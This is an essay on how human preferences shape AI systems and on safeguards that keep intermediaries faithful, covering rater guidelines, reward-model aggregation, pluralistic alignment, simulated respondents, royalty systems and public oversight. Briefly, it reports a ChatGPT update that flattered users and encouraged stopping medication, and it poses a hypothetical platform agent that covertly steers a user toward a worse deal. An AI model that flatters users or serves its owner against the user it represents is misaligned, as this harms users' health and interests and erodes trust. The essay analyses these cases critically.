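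Suppose our nonfiction writer takes a rating job and compares two answers to a political question. She prefers the one that presents both sides. But under her guidelines, she must avoid answers that claim both sides have merit when they do not, and the vendor's checkers think this is such a case. She marks down the answer she likes, and the dataset records her choice as a human preference. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave raters a rule like this and also told them to look for "woke ideology", according to a Business Insider investigation that CBS News describes.

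A rater who ignores the guidelines might lose the job. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites research showing that raters under heavy workloads and strict quality checks tend to put the client's expectations before their own views. Hiring a more diverse group of raters therefore adds less diversity to the data than one might expect.

Companies have good reasons to write guidelines, however. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree, because some report company policy and others their own opinion. Some answers may not reflect any real opinion. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from the data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Such filtering may improve the data, but it gives whoever sets the filter a lot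 of influence over what counts as harmful.

### What vendors decide and what they pay

Vendors sometimes add rules of their own. Surge AI had a list of websites that raters working on Claude could and could not use. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, Surge reportedly drew up the list independently, and Anthropic said it knew nothing about it. Futurism describes separate Surge guidelines on medical advice, hate speech and other sensitive subjects. A vendor's rule can therefore affect a chatbot even if neither the public nor the AI company chose it.

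Raters often cannot tell whom they are working for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), follows Katya, a former journalist who lost her marketing work to AI and joined Mercor. She wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them, for a project that stopped two days after she started, and managers called the buyer only "the client". A rater on Google's systems told the Guardian that "we had no idea where it was going", in a report that Casilli (2025) discusses in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

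Vendors rarely publish both what they charge and what they pay raters, but Time magazine obtained both figures for one project in 2023. OpenAI agreed to pay the vendor Sama $12.50 an hour, and Kenyan workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, or about 11 to 16 percent of that rate. Sama said the rate also covered benefits, supervisors and other costs. These workers labelled violent and sexual text for a safety filter, so the figures may not apply to people who compare chatbot answers.

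Experts earn far more. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The higher rate pays for their expertise but gives them no authority over the model.

### How one score can hide a minority

Even if every rater reported an honest opinion, the reward model would still have to combine them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of government aid for low-income students. Suppose it has 100 users:

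| | High-income students | Low-income students |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 |
| Effect of leaving out the grant | Gain of 1 point each | Loss of 20 points each |
| Answer they choose | Without the grant | With the grant |

Leaving out the grant gains 80 points and loses 400, so it makes the students worse off by 320 points in total. But the reward model learns only that 80 percent of choices favoured the answer without the grant. The standard formula converts a difference in scores *d* into a probability of being chosen:

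probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

For a probability of 80 percent, *d* is about 1.39, so the answer without the grant scores about 1.39 higher and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The gap would be the same whether each low-income student lost one point or 2,000.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the students' income "hidden context", because it affects their choices but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn evenly at random and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

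A Borda count can differ from a majority vote. Suppose that only 60 of the 100 students have high incomes, and that the chatbot can now omit the grant, mention it briefly or explain it at length. The 60 rank omission first, the brief mention second and the long explanation last. The other 40 rank the brief mention first and omission last.

| Answer | Against omission | Against brief mention | Against long explanation | Average |
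|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Brief mention | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long explanation | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief mention wins, although 60 students prefer the omission to it. If the company had not included the long explanation, the omission would have won. Whoever chooses the candidate answers can therefore change the result without changing anyone's opinion.

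Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 60 students falsely claimed to prefer the long explanation to the brief mention, the brief mention's average would fall to 40 percent and the omission would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users giving feedback might try it.

### When averaging works better

The problem is less severe if people with weak preferences choose inconsistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies choices that are partly random, where a small difference in value produces a nearly even split. In the first example, suppose that each of the 80 high-income students picks the answer without the grant only 55 percent of the time, while low-income students almost never pick it. That answer then wins about 44 percent of comparisons, and the reward model correctly favours the answer with the grant. This works because the split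 reflects how strongly people feel, which it no longer does if the 80 students have a mild preference but choose the same way every time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that standard preference learning ranks answers by their average value when hidden context affects every answer in the same random way. But no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover that average. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be useful, because a system that catered to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

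Their remedy is a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The data didn't show which standard each rater had used, but the model still detected the conflict. With the standard method, the model rated a harmful answer above a safe one in 25 percent of cases. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, that fell to 13 percent, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. The same approach could flag the Pell Grant answer as divisive, but somebody would still have to decide whether the low-income students' interests should prevail.

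### Who gets asked

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), built by academic and industry researchers, records who gave each judgement in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to talk to the models on subjects of their choice. Participants described their backgrounds and values and rated the answers, without guidelines on what made an answer good.

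The choice of participants changed which models ranked highest. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic, with one model doing well in conversations about controversial subjects but badly in unguided ones. With samples of only 100 people, chance alone could change which of the leading models ranked first.

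Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting small groups choose a model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the population appeared slightly better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off. This resembles the Pell Grant problem, but with real ratings instead of invented ones. No model satisfied a majority. Even the best choice for the American sample was people's favourite in only 45 percent of comparisons with up to three other models.

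PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participation "remains thin", partly because people who give feedback seldom share in the profits.

A larger study suggests that recruiting more people would not be enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone grieving. Their preferences varied widely within every country. But the English answers of 21 language models clustered around secular and individualist values, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

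Raters are limited in what they can express because they usually choose between answers that a model has written. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking it to write four answers with diverse values raised that to 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect and publish more than 233,000 comparisons. An AI model classified the values each answer reflected and was right in 80 to 91 percent of test cases, so the 15 and 60 percent figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

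### Three meanings of pluralism

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to represent people's disagreements instead of averaging their views. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate three goals. A model can present the range of views that people hold, adopt a particular view on request, or give each answer as often as a population would. If half of a city's residents want more car-free streets, the third kind of model would support the idea in half of its answers on the question.

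None of these goals determines whose views count. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of the same size answer yes to a question. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second gets both badly wrong, yet it matches the overall result of 50 percent. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism and related subjects and found that only 29 specified both a goal and a real group of people to measure it against. A company can therefore describe a model as pluralistic without showing that it represents any particular minority.

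### Simulated respondents

Asking thousands of people is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer in their place. They give the model details about a survey respondent, such as age, income and politics, and record its reply. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) found that simulated votes in American presidential elections closely matched those of real respondents with the same backgrounds.

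Agents predict people's answers better when given longer descriptions of those people. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The agents predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If a person repeats 80 percent of her answers, her agent would get about 68 percent right. Agents based on interviews were more accurate than agents given only demographic details, and their accuracy varied less across racial and political groups.

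Other tests were less encouraging. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that ChatGPT's simulated Americans varied less than real ones. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the results, as did repeating the same prompt three months later. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models asked to speak as members of a demographic group often answered more like outsiders imagining the group than like its members.

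A simulation that is good enough to test survey questions may still be a poor representative. It can match a national average while misrepresenting the groups within it, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example. The people it simulates may also never have agreed to be represented. Park and colleagues' participants agreed to interviews, but a company with our writer's decade of Reddit posts could build an imitation of her and ask it about political chatbots without telling her, so she could not correct its answers.

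### Digital representatives and the Habermas Machine

A digital representative is a model that stands in for a particular person in a collective decision. Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to write the comments that individual participants would have made on a draft group statement. They counted a representative as successful if the group would reach an equivalent outcome with it in the person's place. This standard is less demanding than predicting the person's exact words, but it could miss cases where a model poorly represents someone whose comments seldom change the outcome.

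*Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on Brazilians' choices between policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than a rule that assumed they always agreed with the candidate closest to their politics. Adding the predictions to a small sample also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted. A representative like this could be useful on the many questions a person has no time to consider, provided she can overrule it.

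The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built, uses predictions about people but keeps the people involved. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select statements for the group to consider.
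4. Members rank and criticise what they see, the machine writes revisions, and the members choose between them.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The best statements respected the majority's position but also included dissenting views.

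The human mediators were other participants, so the comparison does not show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator. The machine also does not check whether opinions are factually correct. But its errors do less damage than a simulated respondent's would, because members can reject a statement that misrepresents them. People's views also changed, which suggests that a digital representative trained on what somebody thought before a discussion may defend an opinion she would have given up.

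### A guarantee for groups that are large enough

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. Fish and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, instead produce a short list of statements that represents different groups in proportion to their size. Suppose 100 people give their opinions and the list will have five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. A language model then repeats two steps until the list is complete:

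1. It writes the statement with the highest possible rating from the 20th most favourable person among those remaining.
2. It assigns the statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, and removes them from the pool.

If any 20 people would all rate some statement at least, say, 4 out of 5, the procedure guarantees that at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate 4 or more. All 20 are still in the pool at the start of the first round that removes any of them, so their shared statement is available and would get at least 4 from 20 people. The model picks a statement that also gets at least 4 from 20 people. Everyone assigned to it therefore rates it 4 or more, including anyone from the group who is removed in that round.

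In the Pell Grant example, the 20 low-income students would be just numerous enough to be guaranteed a statement that at least one of them, but not necessarily all 20, rates highly. With a list of four statements, a group would need 25 people, so the low-income students would have no guarantee. The organiser can therefore decide which minorities are protected by choosing the length of the list. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should settle questions like this, such as how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council advised by experts.

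The simplest form of the proof also assumes that the language model can find the best of all possible statements and predict everyone's ratings correctly. Fish and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for models that make limited errors, but those errors are hard to measure for people who never see the statement. One person's rating of 4 also has to mean roughly the same as another's. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements.

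This is much better for minorities than a single average score. But a chatbot that has to give one answer cannot follow five conflicting statements at once, so the company would still decide how to turn the list into behaviour.

### Agents that belong to a platform

The systems described so far represent people to an organiser. A personal agent would instead act for one user in ordinary dealings, including licensing. Jurcys and Fenwick propose "agentic copyright", in which AI agents negotiate permission, credit and payment for creators. These agents could make individual negotiations affordable.

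Because of the data externality, however, cheap negotiation does not give a writer more leverage. To gain leverage, agents would have to bargain together, but Jurcys and Fenwick list collusion, conflict and poor coordination between agents among the ways such a market could fail. They want laws, technical rules and institutions to supervise the agents, and do not expect agents to replace existing intermediaries.

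A platform that supplies the agent could also bias its advice. Suppose our writer asks her agent where to license a book. One marketplace would pay her $1,000, while another would pay her $900 and give the platform a $150 referral fee. If the platform designed the agent to give equal weight to her income and the platform's, the agent would recommend the second marketplace, because the total is $1,050. She would lose $100 and probably never know. A human agent on commission can have a similar conflict, but a platform could build the same bias into millions of agents at once.

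The agent would also know things she would hide from a buyer. If she tells it that she needs money and would accept $800 for a licence, an AI company that owns the agent could offer her $800 instead of the $2,500 she might otherwise have received. A representative needs this information to bargain well, so she can't protect herself simply by telling it nothing.

Advertising creates a milder version of the conflict. Zoë Hitzig, who worked on OpenAI's CoVal dataset, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans to put adverts in ChatGPT. According to CNN (2026), Hitzig warned that the archive of what users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs could be used to manipulate them. OpenAI says that it will label adverts and that they won't influence answers. Tech Brew reports that Hitzig expects the company to face "strong incentives to override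 its own rules". This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that an advert has changed an answer. OpenAI also has a reason to keep its promise, because users who stopped trusting ChatGPT could switch to a competitor. But they would first have to notice the bias, which is difficult when each person sees only their own conversations.

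## Safeguards that keep a representative faithful, and how well they work

Many safeguards work only if somebody notices a failure and acts, while those with the best records require little of the people they protect. A user who can't see that her AI agent is biased has no reason to replace it, and even a trustee with a strict duty of loyalty has little to fear until a member sues.

### Paying performers without going through the label

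Internet radio stations in the United States can play almost any released recording without negotiating with its owner, as long as they pay royalties at rates set by a government board. The money goes to SoundExchange, a nonprofit. The copyright statute, as published by GovInfo, requires that half go to the recording's owner, usually a label, and 45 percent to the featured artists. The other 5 percent must go to session musicians and backing singers through two funds. Labels and unions jointly appoint the funds' independent administrators.

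SoundExchange's *Unaudited Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how the money moves:

1. A station pays its royalties and reports which recordings it played.
2. SoundExchange deducts its costs.
3. It divides the rest of that station's payment according to plays. If $100 remains and the station played 10,000 recordings equally often, each recording earns one cent.
4. It pays the label and the featured artist separately and sends the session performers' money to the two funds.

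The label never handles the artist's share, so it can't keep that money to recover an advance. SoundExchange also credits artists who never joined, but they have to register before it can pay them.

Artists usually receive less when the money goes through a label. Britain's competition regulator, in the Competition and Markets Authority's *Executive summary* (2022) of its study of music streaming, found that new artists' contracts with major labels paid an average royalty of 23.3 percent in 2021. Some older contracts pay 15 percent. For every $1,000 that a radio service pays for recordings, the three arrangements compare as follows:

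| Who gets the money | SoundExchange | Label, 23.3% royalty | Label, 15% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | $468 | $767 | $850 |
| Featured artist | $422 | $233 | $150 |
| Session performers | $47 | $0 | $0 |
| Administration | $63 | Paid by the label | Paid by the label |

The SoundExchange column uses its 2025 administrative rate of 6.3 percent. The label's larger share isn't all profit, because labels pay for advances and promotion without knowing which artists will succeed. The regulator found no substantial and sustained excess profits at the major labels.

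The statutory split applies only when a service relies on the statutory licence. If a label licenses a service directly, the artist's contract determines her pay. Pandora, a personalised radio service, signed direct deals with the major labels in the mid-2010s. CMU, a music business publication, pointed out that the labels could then have taken all the money and paid artists at contract rates. The labels instead kept sending the performers' half through SoundExchange.

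CMU's *Universal Music criticised over unannounced change to Pandora payments* (2023) reports that Universal stopped doing this in 2022 without a formal announcement. An artist on a 15 percent royalty lost about two-thirds of her Pandora income, and session musicians lost their 5 percent. Universal argued that Pandora had added on-demand features and become the kind of service for which labels negotiate their own terms. But Pandora still used the statutory licence for recordings its direct deals didn't cover. Artists' business managers discovered the change when royalties suddenly dropped, and an artist without one might never have noticed.

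SoundExchange also has weaknesses. After three years, it can use royalties it has failed to distribute to offset its costs, so it has less reason to look for the people it owes. Half of its 18 board members represent artists, but the artists it cannot find are unlikely to be on the board. Its administrative rate rose from 4.3 percent in 2023 to 6.3 percent in 2025. It also relies on services to pay in full. Distributions fell from $1,054 million in 2024 to $992 million in 2025, which SoundExchange attributes partly to underpayment by SiriusXM, a satellite broadcaster it is suing.

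American AI licences are direct deals too, and no statute fixes the performers' share. A rule like the 5 percent one would have given session musicians some of the money from Suno and Udio. But radio royalties depend on lists of what each station played, and there is no play count for a recording used to train a model.

### Payments that a contract cannot take away

An unwaivable right to payment would have protected artists from Universal's change, because performers keep such a right whatever contract they sign. Belgium created one in 2022. A musician there who transfers her online rights to a label can still claim payment from the streaming service, but only through a collecting society.

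An older European right shows why the method of collection matters. Since 1992, EU law has given actors a right to payment, which they can't waive, when somebody rents out a film they appear in. The right brings in very little, according to the *Performers' Rights Study* (2022) by AEPO-ARTIS, an association of 37 performers' organisations. EU law doesn't require collecting societies to collect the payment and lets each country decide who owes it, so in many countries an actor would have to pursue the money herself. The association blames this for the low revenue. Its members would gain from compulsory collection, but the explanation is plausible.

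A more recent right has the same problem. Since the 2019 copyright directive, performers have been able to demand better terms if their pay turns out to be disproportionately low. AEPO-ARTIS (2024) concluded that very few had succeeded. Performers hesitate to confront producers because they fear losing future work.

Who pays also affects how much people receive. Spanish performers' compensation for private copying came to about €16.3 million in 2011. The government then replaced the levy that funded it with payments from the national budget, and in 2015 the performers' societies collected only €1.5 million. By 2020, after the budget system was abolished, the figure had risen back to €14.3 million. If a right to payment for AI training were funded from a state budget, the payments could shrink in the same way.

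Spain also gives screenwriters and directors an unwaivable payment. CISAC's *Remuneration Rights are key to the sustainability of screenwriters and directors* describes a study of 685 authors, which found that the payment reaches around 60 percent of them and provides about 13 percent of their income. It averages more than €60,000 over a career, or about €2,000 a year over three decades. Panorama Audiovisual (2026) reports that half of the authors would surely consider leaving the profession without it. The collecting societies that presented the study have an interest in the result, and people who say they would leave a job often stay.

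These figures also can't establish that the right raises total pay. A producer might offer a screenwriter €18,000 instead of €20,000 if the screenwriter expects another €2,000 from her society. The right would still give her a share of the revenue from an unexpected hit, but it wouldn't change her average income.

Belgium's law may not survive in its present form. Google, Meta, Spotify and Sony argued before the EU's highest court that it makes platforms pay more than the 2019 directive intended (Stanciuc 2026, *Big Tech fights Belgium's creator-pay law at EU court*). The European Commission told the court that the law went too far and interfered with freedom of contract (Newman 2026, *Belgian copyright regime exceeds EU law, EU court told*). The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, considers such rights lawful. Opponents complain that platforms would pay twice for the same music,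 but Spanish courts rejected that argument against a similar right (Infojustice).

In November 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice of the EU largely accepted the principle, in an opinion that does not bind the judges and is summarised in the court's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). He thinks a country may separate the right to authorise a use from the right to receive payment for it, provided that the law prevents double payment, does not obstruct licences that cover several countries, and leaves performers free to authorise a use without charge. The last condition could weaken the safeguard if labels could insist on free authorisation in their contracts.

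The Belgian payment covers streaming and video-sharing services, so musicians would need new legislation to claim it from an AI company. A Commission consultation that closed in November asked about AI and performers' remuneration as separate subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

### Consent for each use

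In 2001, EU law gave performers the power to refuse online uses of their performances, so in theory each service would have needed their permission. But AEPO-ARTIS found that almost every performer has to transfer this power to the producer in a standard contract. Many did so when the power's main purpose was to fight piracy, and labels later used it to license music to Spotify.

Consent therefore protects people only if they can't give it all away in advance. HarperCollins had to ask its authors about AI because they had kept those rights. A law could give other people the same protection by requiring permission for each new kind of use and voiding any earlier blanket permission. The law would have to define a new use precisely, or a publisher could treat training a chatbot and training a translation tool as the same use.

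The party that asks for consent can influence the answer. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested website privacy notices on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while listing detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. A publisher that earns half the revenue from every AI licence could design its emails to authors in similar ways. The effect may be smaller, because people probably think harder about licensing a book than about dismissing a cookie notice.

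Repeated requests can also wear people down. If twenty AI companies each wanted our nonfiction writer's book for five uses, she would have a hundred decisions to make. She could give her agent standing instructions, such as refusing all training but allowing search, and ask to see only the offers those instructions don't cover. That would save her time, but the agent would decide which offers they cover.

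### Leaving with the work

A representative has more reason to behave well if people can leave and take their work with them. Recording contracts offer some evidence. The Competition and Markets Authority found that 66 percent of new artists' contracts with major labels in 2012 let the label own the recordings forever, compared with 26.4 percent in 2021. The average royalty rose from 19.7 to 23.3 percent over the same period.

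Artists could increasingly release music without a traditional label, and some had built an audience before they signed, which gave them more leverage. The threat to leave may have won artists better terms, but the better terms alone don't prove that it did. The regulator also found that labels compete mainly for artists who are already popular or likely to become so. Artists who signed older contracts gained nothing from the change.

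The law can also let people end an agreement they have signed. American authors can generally end a transfer of copyright after 35 years, whatever their contract says, unless the work belonged to an employer from the start. That is far too long to wait in AI licensing, where HarperCollins's deal lasts three years.

Withdrawing data from an intermediary is less effective than withdrawing a copyright. When 140,000 people exported their Reddit posts to Vana, Reddit kept its own copies and could go on licensing them. A right to leave would therefore have to include deleting the data or ending the intermediary's licence to use it.

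Departures can also hurt the members who stay. In the example of a thousand similar people, ten who left and sold separately would take away about nine-tenths of the others' leverage. The example exaggerates the effect, because no ten writers could replace 990 others, but the freedom to leave does conflict with the leverage of those who stay. A notice period is a reasonable compromise, since it lets a dissatisfied member leave but not in the middle of a negotiation.

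### A duty to answer the public

France and East Belgium have both asked citizens chosen by lot to advise on policy, but they made very different promises about what they would do with the advice.

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 French citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. The Citizens' Convention for Climate delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

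The government later weakened other proposals. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When the convention met again in February 2021, its members rated the government's use of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. Macron's promise had no legal force, so they could do little more than complain.

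The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region, which has fewer than 80,000 people, promised less and wrote it into law in 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens chooses the subjects, and a separate assembly, also drawn by lot, studies each one. The procedure then continues as follows:

1. The assembly presents its recommendations to members of parliament and the responsible minister.
2. The politicians reply in writing, say what they will do and give reasons for anything they reject.
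3. The two sides discuss the reply in public.
4. They meet again about a year later to check what has happened.

The East Belgian procedure looks like the better safeguard. Politicians can still reject every proposal, but they can't quietly drop one, and the citizens choose the subjects, which France's convention could not do. Comparing two places can't establish that the procedure led to more action, though. The East Belgian citizens also advise politicians they may meet in the street, which probably makes the citizens harder to ignore.

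An AI company could adopt the same procedure with little effort. Anthropic would have had to list all 75 principles from its 2023 consultation, mark each as adopted, changed or rejected, and explain why. OpenAI did something similar when it published reasons for refusing two proposals. But politicians who give poor reasons risk losing votes, while a company risks only bad publicity. A duty to respond would therefore probably achieve less at an AI company, particularly if the company could abandon it at any time.

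### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009, Facebook users protested against new terms of service because they thought the company was claiming permanent rights over their content. Facebook withdrew the terms and introduced a system in which users would vote on any proposed change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30 percent of active users took part.

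| Vote | Votes cast | Result | Approximate votes needed to bind Facebook | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 665,000 | 74% for the new terms | 60 million | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 87% against a new data policy | 270 million | Adopted it |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88% against ending the votes, among other changes | 300 million | Ended the votes |

Turnout never reached half a percent. Facebook followed the majority in 2009, when the two agreed, and overruled it in both 2012 votes. The company argued that the system had rewarded the number of comments over their quality. This was fair, since campaigners could trigger a vote by having thousands of people post the same text. The few voters were also self-selected, so the 88 percent was a poor guide to what a billion users wanted.

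Facebook's turnout threshold made its promise almost worthless. SAG-AFTRA's members ratified their 2026 contract on a turnout of 19.3 percent, which would have fallen short of that threshold. A fixed percentage also becomes harder to reach as a company gains users who rarely think about its rules.

Drawing voters by lot would solve the turnout problem. If Facebook had invited 1,000 random users and paid them to study the proposal, a majority of that group could have bound the company without 300 million votes. The group would also have been more representative than the users who chose to vote. Nobody has tested a binding vote of this kind at a large AI company.

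A binding decision also needs a subject that ordinary people can judge. Bachmann and colleagues note that a model's architecture is too technical for most of the public, but people may have views on the properties it affects, such as energy use or how well its outputs can be explained. A vote could set a limit on one of these and leave engineers to decide how to meet it.

Another flaw in Facebook's system, which a lottery would not fix, was that the company had written the rule and could repeal it. To bind an AI company, a promise has to be in a form the company can't change alone, such as a statute or a contract that an outside body can enforce. Users could read Facebook's terms to see whether they had changed, but would find it much harder to tell whether a model was following a rule they had voted for. An independent tester would therefore need access to the model.

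### Reports that need no invitation

In consultations, the organiser usually picks the questions, so people can't easily raise a problem the organiser hasn't thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later.

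Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that this was partly luck. Flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny posts, whereas a fault that harms a small group may never attract attention. They propose a permanent system with three parts:

1. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns.
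3. A pattern that meets a stated condition leads to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier model.

Suppose blind people make up 5 percent of a chatbot's users but send 200 of its 1,000 problem reports, rather than the 50 their share would suggest. Either the chatbot fails them more often or they are more willing to complain. If the administrator assumes that no group is more than twice as likely as others to report the same problem, willingness alone could explain only about 95 of the 200. The rest would justify an investigation, though this depends on that assumption.

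Two American databases show why the second part matters. Regulators search reports of side effects after vaccination for unusual patterns, and these reports helped establish that the heart inflammation associated with COVID-19 vaccines mostly affected younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Customers get an answer, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the complaints.

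Outside groups can collect reports without a company's permission. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked YouTube users to flag videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed anything as a result. FairFare, which collects ride-hailing drivers' pay records, had more success. Its figures helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

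Whoever runs such a database is also an intermediary. An AI company has the most information and can fix a fault directly, but it can also hide an embarrassing pattern. An independent group has less reason to hide anything, but it usually relies on grants and may close when they run out. Organised campaigns can flood either one's database with false reports, and people who don't know the database exists won't use it.

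Vaccine regulators also have advantages that an outside group monitoring a chatbot lacks. They know roughly how many doses people have received, so they can estimate how common a side effect is, and they can restrict a vaccine. An outside group seldom knows how many conversations a chatbot has had, and can only publish its findings or go to court. Dai, Raji and colleagues say they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so it is reasonable to hope that one would be valuable, but this is unproven.

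### Which safeguard for which failure

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The intermediary keeps or delays the individual's money | A payment system, usage records and usually a law | Strong for digital radio; untested for AI training |
| Unwaivable payment | A contract takes the payment away | Compulsory collection, and possibly lower fees up front | Moderate, but much of it comes from groups that collect the money |
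| Consent for each use | The intermediary sells uses nobody agreed to | Many requests and a smaller catalogue | Moderate that blanket transfers and the form of the request undermine it |
| Right to leave with data or works | The intermediary takes members for granted | Weaker collective bargaining | Weak; recording contracts improved as artists gained other options |
| Duty to publish how input was used | The organiser quietly drops proposals | Staff time | Weak to moderate; two public assemblies, none at an AI company |
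| Binding decisions | The organiser overrules the public | Less freedom for the company, and outside enforcement | Strong that Facebook's threshold failed; almost none for better designs |
| Public reporting of harms | The organiser never asks about a problem | Long-term funding and protection against false reports | Strong for vaccines; mostly anecdotal for AI |
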